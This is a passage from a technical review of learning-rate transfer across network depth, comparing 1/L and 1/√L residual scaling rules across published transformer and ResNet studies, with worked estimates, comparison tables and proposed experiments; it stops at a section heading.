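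Neighbouring learning rates in the GPT-2 sweep differ by a factor of 2 or 2.5. AdamW's drift is therefore a single step on the grid, and a smaller drift with Muon could have gone unnoticed. The AdamW result still differs from that of Dey and colleagues, who saw no such drift at the same width and depths with almost the same number of tokens. The two studies used different data, batch sizes and learning rate schedules.

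### A larger test in normalised transformers

The sweeps described so far used small models and short runs. Shigida and colleagues trained much larger models with νGPT, their version of nGPT. These models had a width of 1,224 and 8 to 128 layers, which gave them 0.39 to 2.55 billion parameters. Each run lasted 80,000 steps and used about 21 billion tokens, so even the deepest model was trained on about 8 tokens per parameter.

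In nGPT, the residual multipliers are trainable. νGPT starts them at a value proportional to 1/L, a rule taken from CompleteP, and does not change the learning rate with depth. Its best learning rate transferred well from 8 to 128 layers. The original nGPT, which starts the multipliers at 0.05 at every depth, transferred almost as well, although its deepest models were somewhat unstable. νGPT was slightly more stable and had a slightly lower loss.

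This sweep shows that the 1/L rule is safe at a larger scale, but it is weak evidence that the rule is needed. Shigida and colleagues suggest that the original multipliers may start so small that depth corrections would matter only in far deeper networks. Training also changes the multipliers, so the starting value doesn't determine the final α. In the original nGPT, the average multiplier at the end of training fell with depth, roughly as 1/√L, with large differences between blocks.

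Shigida and colleagues describe transfer at α = 1 as apparently "uncontested" in the literature, but note that it may reduce feature diversity. Boris Hanin is an author of both their paper and the CompleteP paper, so the two are not fully independent. "Uncontested" also fits transformers better than residual networks with one matrix per block, where Yang and colleagues saw a shift.

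## The view that dividing by the square root of the depth works too

If only the 1/L rule transfers, the best learning rate should drift with depth under 1/√L in any network whose blocks contain two or more weight matrices. Several groups have trained such networks, including transformers, with 1/√L and found that the best rate stayed nearly fixed. Most of them accept that the 1/L rule works and dispute only that it is the only one that does.

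### Image models

Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, arrived at the 1/√L multiplier at about the same time as Yang, Yu and colleagues. Their main test used convolutional ResNets, image models that slide small filters across a picture, with one convolution per residual block and no normalisation layers. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under µP was the same at every width but changed with depth. Under the standard parametrization, the best rate did not transfer across depth either. With the 1/√L multiplier, it stayed consistent across both width and depth.

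A block with one convolution behaves like a block with one weight matrix, so this result fits the theory behind Depth-µP but doesn't test the disputed case. Two other experiments do test it. In a more conventional ResNet, with two convolutions per block and normalisation, the normalisation layers alone made the best learning rate somewhat more consistent across depth. Adding a multiplier of 3/√L made it much more consistent. The researchers chose the constant 3 to strengthen feature learning at the depths they could train.

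They also trained vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, with Adam. The runs lasted 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 10 epochs on ImageNet. The best learning rate transferred across depth with the 1/√L multiplier, whether or not the model had normalisation layers. It also transferred in models that had normalisation and no multiplier, so these sweeps can't show that the multiplier is necessary for transfer. The multiplier did keep the loss improving as layers were added, whereas without it the benefit levelled off in the deeper models.

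Bordelon and colleagues explain the transfer by the limit that networks approach as width and depth grow. They looked for a scaling rule under which the output converges to a definite function, the features change at a rate that depends on neither width nor depth, and finite networks stay as close to the limit as possible. They derived the limit with dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces individual neurons with averages over them. The limit combines the jagged random path that 1/√L produces with a smooth learned drift of order 1.

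An infinite network is impossible to train, so the averaged output of networks with width 512 and depth 128 served as a stand-in. After 250 training steps, the gap between a wide network of depth L and the stand-in shrank as 1/L. In narrow networks, extra depth did not close the gap because the error from the width dominated. The limit exists regardless of the details of convolution. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds the same behaviour in linear residual networks. Their activity diverges at a fixed learning rate if the multiplier stays constant, but the learning rate transfers if the multiplier is 1/√L.

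### Attention at infinite depth

The 2023 limit equations describe blocks with one matrix. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) applied the same method to transformers. They found that as depth goes to infinity, the weights inside every attention and MLP block stay at their initial values unless α = 1, although the vector h still changes by an amount of order 1.

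If the length d of the query and key vectors also goes to infinity, the attention scores of an untrained network shrink to zero, because µP divides them by d. They stay at zero however long training lasts, because the weights are frozen. Each position then attends equally to all the positions it can see, and the attention block only averages them.

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan concluded that each exponent has a drawback. With α = 1, the attention layers learn, but an untrained deep network loses the structure that its random blocks would otherwise give to the features. With α = 1/2, the network keeps that structure, but the layers stay static during training.

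Their experiments on depth used α = 1, so they don't compare the rules. In vision transformers, a 64-layer model learned more slowly at first than a 4-layer one but ended with similar features. In small language models with eight attention heads of size 8, extra layers gave little or no benefit after 10,000 steps. The case against α = 1/2 comes from the infinite limit alone. Going from 4 to 64 layers under the 1/√L rule makes the relative weight changes four times smaller, but doesn't come close to freezing them.

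### Transfer under both exponents

In December 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple made the most direct challenge to the claim that α must be 1. They started from CompleteP's rules and left α free. They also added rules for query-key normalisation, which many recent transformers use to rescale the query and key vectors before the attention block compares them. These layers need their own width rule because all the attention heads share one set of gains.

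The team trained language models on RedPajama, an open text dataset, with a cosine learning rate schedule and three random seeds per setting. The best learning rate transferred across depth at both α = 1/2 and α = 1. Query-key normalisation made training more stable, which could have hidden a weakness in one of the rules, so the team repeated the test without it. Transfer at α = 1/2 still did not break down.

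For the largest model, the best loss was slightly lower at α = 1/2. Dey and colleagues found the opposite when they compared losses, but they used a learning rate tuned at 2 layers for every model. The Apple comparison takes the lowest point of each curve, so a poorly transferred rate can't have put either rule at a disadvantage. The difference is small and concerns one model size, so it is better evidence that α = 1/2 does no harm than that it helps.

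### Weights of fixed length

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests the square-root rule with MuonH, a variant of the Muon optimiser. After every step, MuonH rescales each weight matrix to its initial norm. It also scales each update to that norm before applying the learning rate, so the learning rate is the relative size of the step. At η = 0.016, a step moves a matrix by about 1.6% of its norm. MuonH doesn't need weight decay, because weight decay would only shrink the matrix and the rescaling would undo that.

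The researchers prove a depth condition that matches the one for Adam. If L is the depth and m is the residual multiplier, the learning rate η must scale as 1/(L·m). It therefore falls as 1/√L when m = 1/√L and stays constant when m = 1/L, which is CompleteP's rule. The theorem permits both, and the researchers chose m = 1/√L because it is a standard way to stabilise deep networks.

They then swept the learning rate in steps of 0.002 for models with 8 to 24 layers. With the rule, the best rate was between 0.014 and 0.016 at every depth. Without it, the best rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. This contradicts an earlier claim that MuonH transfers across depth unaided. A rate proportional to 1/√L would fall by a factor of 1.7 when the depth triples, close to the measured factor of 2.

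The rule made the best rate easier to predict but did not produce a better model, since the lowest loss at each depth was about the same with and without it. A wrong prediction raises the loss more in a deep network. Without the rule, using a rate of 0.020 instead of the best one raised the loss by 0.023 at 8 layers and by 0.098 at 20 layers.

Three features of the experiment limit what it says about depth:

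- Width grew with depth, at 128 coordinates per layer, so the models ranged from 208 million to 3.8 billion parameters and the sweep tested width and depth rules together.
- The paper gives the training budget both as 10.4 billion tokens and as 50 tokens per parameter, which agree only for the smallest model. A fixed budget seems more likely. The paper also finds that the best rate falls as the number of tokens to the power 0.32, so an 18-fold larger budget for the largest model would have cut its best rate by a factor of about 2.5.
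- The comparison was between the 1/√L rule and no depth rule. The researchers did not try 1/L.

The rule also divides the learning rates of the embedding and output layers by √L, although a network has only one of each at any depth. CompleteP does not scale those rates with depth. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), which covers a related family of optimisers, also finds that they need no depth factor.

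### Repeated layers and distinct layers

The square root in the 1/√L rule depends on each block having its own random weights. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) shows how much this matters in looped transformers, which run the same stack of L layers N times (N is not the width here). With 12 layers and 8 loops, such a model performs as many steps as a 96-layer model but stores only 12 layers of weights.

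Consider a single linear block with a random matrix W and a multiplier c. Each pass replaces h by h + cWh, so after N passes the starting vector has been multiplied by (1 + cW) N times. When these factors are multiplied out, each term uses W in some m of the N passes and skips it in the rest. There are C(N, m) ways to choose the m passes. With shared weights, every choice produces the same vector, Wᵐh, so the C(N, m) copies add up in full. If each pass had its own random matrix, every choice would produce a different vector, nearly at right angles to the others, and most of the sum would cancel. In a very wide network, the squared length of h grows by these factors:

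shared weights: the sum over m of C(N, m)² · c^(2m)

distinct weights: the sum over m of C(N, m) · c^(2m) = (1 + c²)^N

The table gives the growth in the length of h, which is the square root of these factors.

| Weights | Multiplier | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 1/√N | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Shared | 1/√N | 5.4 | 630 |
| Shared | 1/N | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Learned changes add up in the same way, in proportion to N, because one weight update enters all N passes. With a multiplier of 1/N, they sum to order 1 at a learning rate that doesn't depend on N. Wang and colleagues proved for linear networks trained with SGD that this multiplier is the only stable choice that still lets the network learn, and they extended the result to nonlinear networks and Adam under further assumptions. Loops therefore allow only one exponent, rather than the range that distinct layers allow.

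In their full recipe, each block's multiplier is proportional to 1/(N√L), and the Adam learning rate inside blocks is proportional to 1/√L. They tested it on language models with 12, 24 and 48 distinct layers and up to 8 loops, training each on 10 billion tokens. The best base learning rate was 0.00125 for every combination of layers and loops. Without the 1/N factor, the best rate for the 12-layer model fell to 0.00075 at 8 loops, and with a factor of N^(-3/2) instead, it rose to 0.003. The 1/N factor also gave the lowest loss at every loop count above one.

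After 20,000 training steps, the contributions of different loops still pointed in similar directions, except for the last loop. In an ordinary 48-layer model, the contributions of different layers were mostly unrelated, and only those of nearby layers were similar. The result for the ordinary model agrees with Yang and colleagues' argument that training does not make distinct layers similar enough to require 1/L scaling.

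The sweep also tested the square-root rule on distinct layers, and the best base learning rate stayed the same from 12 to 48 layers with 1/√L scaling. This was a weak test of depth, though, because over a fourfold range a learning rate proportional to 1/√L differs from a constant one by only a factor of 2. Wang and colleagues did not run the 1/L version, and their recipe allows either exponent for the distinct layers.

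### A diagnosis of blocks with two layers

Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) accept that 1/√L fails in blocks with two matrices, but they would keep the multiplier and change a learning rate instead. In *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics*, the first version of their work on infinite depth, they trace the failure to the block's first matrix, W₁, which turns h into internal features x. The second matrix, W₂, turns φ(x) into the block's output, where φ is the nonlinear function.

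Under the 1/√L rule, training changes each matrix by only about 1/√L, but the changes in the blocks' outputs add up to order 1 along the network. The internal features x belong to a single block, so their changes don't add up this way and stay at about 1/√L. In a very deep network, each block's first matrix therefore hardly learns any new features. In networks of width 128 trained for 300 steps on CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that the learned change in x shrank as 1/√L, while the learned change in the block's effect on h did not shrink.

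Their correction multiplies the SGD learning rate of W₁ by √L and leaves the learning rate of W₂ unchanged, so that x changes by an amount of order 1 at any depth. Without the correction, the best value of the tuned constant was about 0.5 at depth 3 and about 1 at depths 6 and 9. With it, the best value was 0.5 at all three depths. In a network with 64 blocks, the correction also lowered the training and test losses and raised the accuracy.

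The analysis by Yang and colleagues predicts that this correction can cause instability at greater depth. Once W₁ has changed by about as much as its initial size, the sum of the learned changes across blocks grows as √L, which is a factor of only 1.7 between depths 3 and 9 but 18 between depths 3 and 1,024. The transfer experiment covers the depths at which the correction is least likely to cause instability, and the run with 64 blocks is a comparison at a single depth. The rigorous part of the paper treats only blocks with one matrix, so the evidence for the correction is a scaling argument and these tests.

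### Linearised blocks at practical depths

Linearisation is a property of the infinite limit, and a developer needs to know how far it moves the best learning rate between a particular proxy and a particular target. The block with two weights that explained linearisation can supply a rough estimate. Let r be the change in each weight relative to its initial size in the proxy model, and let the target be ρ times deeper. Under the 1/√L rule, the learned changes in all the blocks add up to an amount proportional to

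2r + r²/√ρ

The second term, the interaction between the two weight changes, shrinks as the target gets deeper. If r is proportional to the learning rate, and the best rate keeps the total the same as in the proxy, then the best base rate has to rise with depth by the factors in the table to make up for the smaller interaction.

| r in the proxy | Target 4 times deeper | 64 times deeper | Infinitely deep |
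|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 2.4 | 6 |

A fully linearised block can therefore transfer well if its weights change only modestly in the proxy. Even for very large r, the factor can't exceed the fourth root of ρ, which is 1.4 for a target 4 times deeper than the proxy and 2.8 for one 64 times deeper. A developer who tunes at 8 layers and trains at 80 would see a drift of about 25% if r is 1, and at most 78% whatever the value of r.

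This estimate is crude, but it agrees in direction with the drift that some experiments found. The best base rate at α = 1/2 rose with depth in the transformers of Dey and colleagues and in those of *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. It also rose in the image networks of Yao and colleagues, but there it doubled between depths 3 and 6, which is more than linearisation alone could produce in this model. A coarse grid or another effect of small depth may account for the rest of the increase.

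The estimate also suggests that a fourfold increase in depth could have changed the best learning rate for the looped transformers by a factor of at most 1.4, which a sweep can easily miss. The hypersphere sweep had a finer grid and could have detected the maximum rise, a factor of about 1.3 for a threefold increase in depth, but it found no such rise. Errors of this size still matter. In the same study, a learning rate 1.4 times too low noticeably reduced the compute efficiency of the larger mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

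Weight decay further weakens the case against linearised blocks. The theory linearises each block around its initial weights and holds the number of training steps fixed as depth grows. At Kosson and colleagues' best settings for width 128, weight decay removes 0.08% of every weight per step at the peak learning rate. If the learning rate averages half its peak over 20,000 steps, only about 1/3,000 of each initial weight remains. In a network four times deeper, the 1/√L rule halves the learning rate, and about 2% remains. The weight matrices then consist almost entirely of past updates, so a linear approximation around the initial weights no longer describes the block. The same decay removes most of the random part that gives the 1/√L rule its feature diversity. Linearisation better describes runs without weight decay, such as the main sweep by Dey and colleagues.

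## Why the depth experiments disagree

The table lists the main tests of depth transfer. A rule "transfers" if the best base learning rate was the same, or nearly the same, at every depth. Transformer blocks count as having two or more layers.

| Test | Architecture | Layers per block | Optimiser | Depths | Training | Rules tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fully connected | 1 | Adam | 8–1,024 | CIFAR-10, 50 epochs | None, 1/√L, 1/L | 1/√L transfers, 1/L drifts |
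| Yang and colleagues | Fully connected | 2 | Adam | 2–1,024 | CIFAR-10, 50 epochs | 1/√L | Drifts |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformer | 2 or more | Adam | 8–128 | 4 billion tokens | Separate sweep at each depth | Final best rate follows 1/√L |
| Dey and colleagues | Transformer | 2 or more | AdamW | 2–128 | 300 million tokens | None, 1/√L, 1/L | Only 1/L transfers |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | Transformer with normalised queries and keys | 2 or more | AdamW | Several | RedPajama text | 1/√L, 1/L | Both transfer |
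| *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* | GPT-2 style | 2 or more | Muon, Shampoo, Sophia | Up to 256 | 300 million tokens | None, 1/√L, 1/L | 1/L transfers, 1/√L drifts |
| *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* | GPT-2 | 2 or more | Muon, MOGA, AdamW | 2–128 | 315 million tokens | 1/L | Transfers, but AdamW's best rate halves at the largest depths |
| Shigida and colleagues | Normalized Transformer | 2 or more | Adam | 8–128 | 21 billion tokens | None, 1/√L, 1/L | None and 1/L transfer, 1/√L drifts |
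| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | Transformer | 2 or more | MuonH | 8–24 | About 10 billion tokens | None, 1/√L | 1/√L transfers |
| Wang and colleagues | Looped transformer | 2 or more | Adam | 12–48 | 10 billion tokens | 1/√L | Transfers |

In transformers, the 1/L rule has worked in every test, but the 1/√L rule has failed in some. Researchers disagree about what a deep transformer needs, and about whether the failures come from the exponent α or another setting.

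### Linearised blocks or similar layers

A block with two matrices can't have both a large random output, which makes neighbouring layers differ, and a full interaction between the changes in its matrices. Yang and colleagues consider the random output essential for transfer, and Dey and colleagues consider the interaction essential. The sweeps suggest that neither is necessary for the best learning rate to stay the same across depths. It stayed the same at α = 1, where the random output fades with depth, and in several transformers at α = 1/2, where the interaction fades.

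*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* reports an experiment similar to those in which Yang and colleagues found no transfer. The researchers trained residual networks with two linear layers per block on CIFAR-10, using AdamW, Muon and MOGA. The best learning rate varied with depth when they used no multiplier, but with a multiplier of 1/L it was about the same across depths for all three optimisers.

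If hyperparameters still transfer when either property is missing, the final loss may be worse instead, but the evidence for this is thin. Dey and colleagues trained a 179-layer model with about 1.5 billion weights at 20 tokens per parameter. Its validation loss was 2.330 under the 1/L rule, 2.386 with no depth rule and 2.417 under 1/√L. Oddly, the 1/√L rule did worse than no rule. It had divided the learning rate inside the blocks by about 9.5, starting from a value tuned at 2 layers, so the model may have been undertrained. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the lowest point of each curve, α = 1/2 did slightly better for their largest model.

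Direct measurements of the two properties come from much simpler networks than transformers. Dey and colleagues measured linearity after a single gradient step in a linear residual network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues measured feature diversity in image classifiers with one matrix per block. Neither measurement shows how linear the blocks of a trained transformer are, or how similar its layers are.

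### Biases and normalisation layers

The learning rates of biases and normalisation layers are the clearest example of a setting that spoils a test when left unscaled, because α = 1/2 fails unless these rates are corrected.

Dey and colleagues found the problem in a ten-step test with a base learning rate of 0.002. Adam can move a bias by up to 0.02 in ten steps. A 2-layer model has four blocks, so its output biases can shift each coordinate of h by up to 0.08. A 128-layer model has 256 blocks, and at α = 1/2 the multiplier shrinks each contribution eightfold, so the biases can shift each coordinate by up to 0.64. The coordinates start at a size of only about 0.06. Dividing the biases' learning rate by 8 as well brings the maximum shift back to 0.08.

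An earlier test of α = 1/2 without this correction could have failed for a reason unrelated to linearised blocks. But a missing correction can't explain the drift that Dey and colleagues found, because their main sweep included it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues scale these learning rates the same way. Stability over ten steps is also a weak test, because the corrected model was stable at α = 1/2 and its best learning rate still drifted in the longer runs.

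### Adam's ε

Mlodozeniec and colleagues criticized how Dey and colleagues scaled Adam's ε. The published rule for the embedding layer was wrong, and the released code applied the same ε to every weight, contrary to the paper's recommendation. In their implementation, the error in the embedding rule was enough to make the model fail a thorough check of whether activations keep their size as it grows. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both errors.

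The errors probably did not affect the depth sweep, because the corrected rule for the embedding and output layers depends only on width, and every model in the sweep had the same width. The sweep's ε was also too small for its scaling to matter much. And the released code is a minimal implementation that reproduces the ten-step test, while the sweeps ran on Cerebras's own hardware.

The direction of the effect also counts against ε as an explanation. At α = 1, gradients inside the blocks of a 128-layer model are about 64 times smaller than in a 2-layer model, but at α = 1/2 they are only about 8 times smaller. If ε were not reduced with depth, it would suppress the updates more under the 1/L rule, the rule that transferred. It would also raise the best learning rate with depth, whereas the AdamW models in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* needed a lower rate at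 the largest depths.

### Normalised queries and keys

Query-key normalisation is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used it and Dey and colleagues did not list it among their components, but α = 1/2 still transferred in the test without it.

The training data probably doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Dey and colleagues used SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated version of the RedPajama dataset that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used. One group also lowered the learning rate along a straight line and the other along a cosine curve. Mlodozeniec and colleagues added a Z-loss, a penalty that keeps the output scores from growing, and ran three seeds per setting. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

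### Normalisation before or after the block

Normalising each block's input gives a model some protection against depth, even without a multiplier. Suppose each block adds a random vector of length 1 to h, which also starts at length 1. After l blocks, the length of h is about √(l + 1), so the hundredth block changes h by only about 10%. As h grows, later blocks change it proportionally less, much as they would with a multiplier of 1/√l.

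The dilution may explain why hyperparameters seemed to transfer across depth in some models with no depth rule, including the vision transformers of Bordelon and colleagues and the Muon models in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. The dilution does not correct the learned changes, which add up in proportion to L rather than √L. A sweep over a modest range of depths can miss the remaining drift.

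The Normalized Transformer (nGPT) rescales each block's output to length 1, moves the hidden state h a small fraction of the way towards that output, and rescales the result. Larger weights can't make a block contribute more, so its influence depends only on the multiplier that sets this fraction, which training can change.

Shigida and colleagues tested the 1/√L rule in this architecture by starting the multipliers in proportion to 1/√L and dividing the learning rate of the hidden weights by √L. The best base learning rate then rose strongly with depth. They concluded that the hidden learning rate should not be divided by √L even when the multipliers start at 1/√L, so the rule failed because of the learning rate cut and not the starting multiplier.

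The trainable multipliers may explain this. The optimiser updates a stored number that starts at 0.03, and the multiplier is proportional to it. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can double that number in about 30 steps, so the starting value soon matters little. Shigida and colleagues call the failure a likely artefact of the architecture, and say it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that α = 1/2 is wrong for ordinary transformers.

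### Adam and Muon

Adam and Muon both discard the overall size of the gradient, so the theory gives them the same depth exponents. The experiments disagree even when they use the same type of optimiser. With AdamW, the 1/√L rule failed for Dey and colleagues but worked for Mlodozeniec and colleagues. With the Muon family, it failed in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* but worked with MuonH.

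The versions of Muon differ, however. MuonH keeps every weight matrix at its initial norm, whereas *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* lets the weights grow and uses AdamW for the embeddings, biases and output layer. The fixed norm is a plausible reason for the different results, because it limits how far a shallow model can move from its starting point.

### How far the proxy's weights move

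The studies may also differ in r, the change in each weight during the proxy's training relative to its initial size. In the estimate from the block with two weights, the drift under 1/√L depends on r.

Dey and colleagues' proxy probably had a large r. Its weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its best learning rate was about 0.004, so at the peak rate one Adam step moved a typical weight by a fifth of its initial size. Over 1,144 steps, with the learning rate falling to zero, r would be about 4 if the signs of successive steps were unrelated, and larger if they tended to be the same. With r that large, the best base rate in the two-weight block should double, or at most rise 2.8-fold, for a target 64 times deeper. But the reported best rates at α = 1/2 rose about fourfold, from 2^-8 to 2^-6.

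If a proxy of the same width and training length instead has weights that start at 0.0625 (the usual 1/√n for n = 256) and a best learning rate of 0.001, then r is about 0.3 and the predicted drift is only 13%. The same rule would seem to fail in one study and succeed in the other. This is a rough calculation from a toy block, and nobody has tested whether it explains the disagreement, but experimenters can easily vary both the initial weight size and the learning rate.

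The second failure at α = 1/2, the drift in the best initialisation scale, may have the same cause as the drift in the best learning rate. Dey and colleagues ran the initialisation sweep at the learning rate that suited the 2-layer model, which was too low for deep models at α = 1/2. Smaller initial weights make each step relatively larger, so a shift in the best initialisation scale could partly compensate for the low learning rate.

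### Judging whether the best rate has moved

Yang and colleagues require every good pair of learning rate and multiplier to transfer, while most later studies fix the multiplier by the scaling rule and sweep only the learning rate. A rule can pass that sweep and still fail the stricter test, so the studies disagree partly because they define "transfer" differently.

Most sweeps report the tested learning rate with the lowest loss, often on a grid where neighbouring values differ by a factor of about two. Suppose the grid contains 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, and the loss is a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate. The sweep then reports 0.002 if the true optimum is just below 0.00283, and 0.004 if it is between 0.00283 and 0.00566. An optimum that moves from 0.0028 to 0.0029 therefore appears to double, while one that moves from 0.0029 to 0.0056 appears not to move. In *On the Depth Transfer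 of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, AdamW's best rate halves, which is one step on such a grid, so the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a factor of four.

Fitting a parabola, as Zhou and colleagues do, uses more of the data, but its precision depends on how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. Suppose the final loss varies by 0.005 between identical runs, and the parabola is fitted to three learning rates a factor of two apart. If a twofold error in the learning rate raises the loss by 0.02, the fitted optimum is typically off by about 6%. If the same error raises the loss by only 0.002, the fitted optimum is typically off by about 80%, but using it would raise the loss by less than 0.002.

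The results also depend on when the models are measured. In the transformers of Yang and colleagues, the best learning rate depended on depth only late in training. At α = 1/2, the deeper models of Dey and colleagues were slow to overtake shallower ones, so a short run may show a failure that a longer run would not. The studies also measured different losses. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the final validation loss, while Yang and colleagues and *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* used training loss.

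### The flat valley at 20 tokens per parameter

Dey and colleagues conclude from the flat valley in their second sweep that more tokens per parameter make training less sensitive to hyperparameters. But the way they set the weight decay in that sweep probably flattened the valley by itself.

In each run they chose the decay coefficient λ so that η·λ·(number of steps) was about 7.1, where η is the learning rate. At a given depth, doubling the learning rate therefore halved λ and left ηλ unchanged. The long-run relative size of an update depends only on ηλ, so changing the learning rate should have little effect except early in training or where training becomes unstable, as Kosson and colleagues also found.

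Shigida and colleagues trained the original nGPT at 20 tokens per parameter without weight decay, growing width and depth together, and its best learning rate clearly changed with size. This also suggests that that much training is not enough to hide a drift in the best learning rate, but only tentatively, because the architecture is different.

Changes in batch size and run length had a smaller effect. At width 256, the formula that Dey and colleagues used gives a batch of 32 sequences for the 2-layer model and 152 for a 63-layer one, which also trains on 2.8 times as many tokens. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divide the batch ratio by the token ratio and scale the learning rate by the square root of the result. By their rule, the best learning rate would rise by about 30% between these two models even if depth had no effect.

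The flat valley weakens the sweep as a test, but it helps engineers because a wrong learning rate does little harm as long as they keep ηλ fixed. An engineer who transfers the learning rate but leaves λ unchanged also changes ηλ, and so no longer moves along the flat direction.

### Experiments that would settle the two questions

To compare the cost of linearised blocks with that of similar layers, an experiment has to change one property without the other. The 1/L and 1/√L rules change both at once. Two modified networks would separate them:

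| | Small random output | Large random output |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the two matrices interact | 1/L rule | 1/L rule plus a frozen random copy of each block, multiplied by 1/√L |
| Changes only add | 1/L rule with each block replaced by its linear approximation | 1/√L rule in a very deep network |

The frozen copy runs in parallel with the trainable block, restoring the differences between neighbouring layers while the trainable block keeps its full interaction. A single block can't do both. Because the copy adds computation, the other networks should include one too, with a multiplier of 1/L. Replacing a block with its linear approximation around its initial weights removes the interaction and leaves the random output small. Weight decay should be off, because it would erase the initial weights that both modifications depend on.

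The experimenter would tune the learning rate separately for each network at each depth and compare the lowest losses. If the frozen copy lowers the loss, similar layers hurt performance. If the linear approximation raises the loss, linearised blocks hurt performance. The sizes of the two effects at 32, 64 and 128 layers would show which matters more at depths people use.

To test whether the exponent causes the 1/√L failures, a team would need to reproduce, in the same code, both the drift that Dey and colleagues found and the transfer that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found. It could then change one difference between the setups at a time: initialisation scale, learning rate schedule, Z-loss, run length or proxy depth. With five depths, nine learning rates a factor of √2 apart, three seeds and two exponents, each configuration would take 270 runs. At 300 million tokens per run, that is 81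 billion tokens, about as many as four runs in the depth sweep by Shigida and colleagues, and the models would be much smaller.

Swapping the initialisation scale is probably the most informative test. If linearisation causes the drift, larger initial weights in the proxy should reduce r and shrink the drift under 1/√L from a factor of two or more to a few tens of percent, without affecting the 1/L rule. If the drift stays the same at every initial scale, the two-weight explanation is wrong. If the drift disappears when the team changes only the schedule or the run length, the training recipe is the cause, not the exponent.

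## What small training runs predict about large ones

A small training run can show which hyperparameters will work best for a large model, even though it doesn't show what loss that model will reach. In Lingle's sweep, the same base learning rate was best at widths 128 and 2,048, while the loss fell from 3.70 at the smaller width to 2.51 at the larger. *Tensor Programs V* calls the best setting a "coarse" property, which settles quickly as width grows, and the loss a "fine" one, which settles more slowly, but it leaves open why.

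Transfer works partly because a small error in a hyperparameter has a much smaller effect on the loss. Suppose the lowest loss at width n is 2 + 100/n, the best learning rate is 64/n doublings away from its value at infinite width, and a twofold error in the rate raises the loss by 0.02. At width 256, the loss is still 0.39 above its limit, and the best rate is off by about 19%. Using that rate in a very wide model raises its loss by only about 0.001, because the increase grows with the square of the error. Transfer works in this example even though the best rate and the loss converge equally fast. There may also be a better reason why it works in real networks, such as the shared strong directions that Ghosh and colleagues measured.

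### One scaling worked by hand

The base model that Dey and colleagues used has a width of 256, 2 layers and four attention heads of size 64. If this model is the proxy for a target with a width of 2,048, 32 layers and 32 heads of the same size, the width grows by a factor of 8 and the depth by a factor of 16. The number of weights outside the embedding and output layers therefore grows 1,024-fold, from 1.6 million to 1.6 billion.

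The table starts from the proxy's tuned learning rate of 0.0039 and initialisation scale of 0.02. The weight decay of 0.1 is only an example. The last column uses the rules for α = 1/2, with Dey and colleagues' corrections for biases and normalisation layers.

| Setting | Proxy | Target, CompleteP | Target, Depth-µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual multiplier | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Initial standard deviation, weights inside blocks | 0.02 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
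| Initial standard deviation, embedding and output weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Multiplier on the final scores | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Learning rate, weights inside blocks | 0.0039 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| Learning rate, biases and normalisation inside blocks | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.00098 |
| Learning rate, embedding, final normalisation and output layers | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| Weight decay λ, weights inside blocks (PyTorch form) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
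| Adam's ε inside blocks | ε | ε/128 | ε/32 |
| Adam's ε, embedding and output layers | ε | ε/8 | ε/8 |

The attention divisor stays the same because the head size does. One equation in the paper's appendix also applies the depth factor to the final normalisation layer, which conflicts with the paper's table. Under CompleteP that factor is 1, so the conflict affects only Depth-µP.

By a rough calculation, both recipes keep the total learned change fixed. One Adam step of size η changes each coordinate of a hidden layer's output by about 0.8·η·n. This change is 0.8 in the proxy, whose four blocks (two per layer) add up to 3.2 if their changes have the same direction. In the CompleteP target, each block's output changes by 0.8, which the multiplier reduces to 0.05, so the 64 blocks add up to 3.2. In the Depth-µP target, each output changes by 0.2, which the multiplier also reduces to 0.05,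 so the total is the same. Copying the proxy's settings without applying any scaling rules would give a total of about 410.

The random outputs of the blocks add up differently. If each has size 1 before the multiplier, their sum has size about 2 in the proxy, 2 in the Depth-µP target and 0.5 in the CompleteP target.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use an equivalent form of the output layer, which drops the multiplier on the final scores and instead divides both the layer's initial standard deviation and its learning rate by 8. This form suits software that saves memory by never storing the full table of scores.

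It is easy to make mistakes in a table like this. The ten-step test that Dey and colleagues ran can catch some of them. *Tensor Programs V* suggests another test that takes little compute, which is to check early in training that wider models have a lower loss, as they should under µP.

### Batch size and training length

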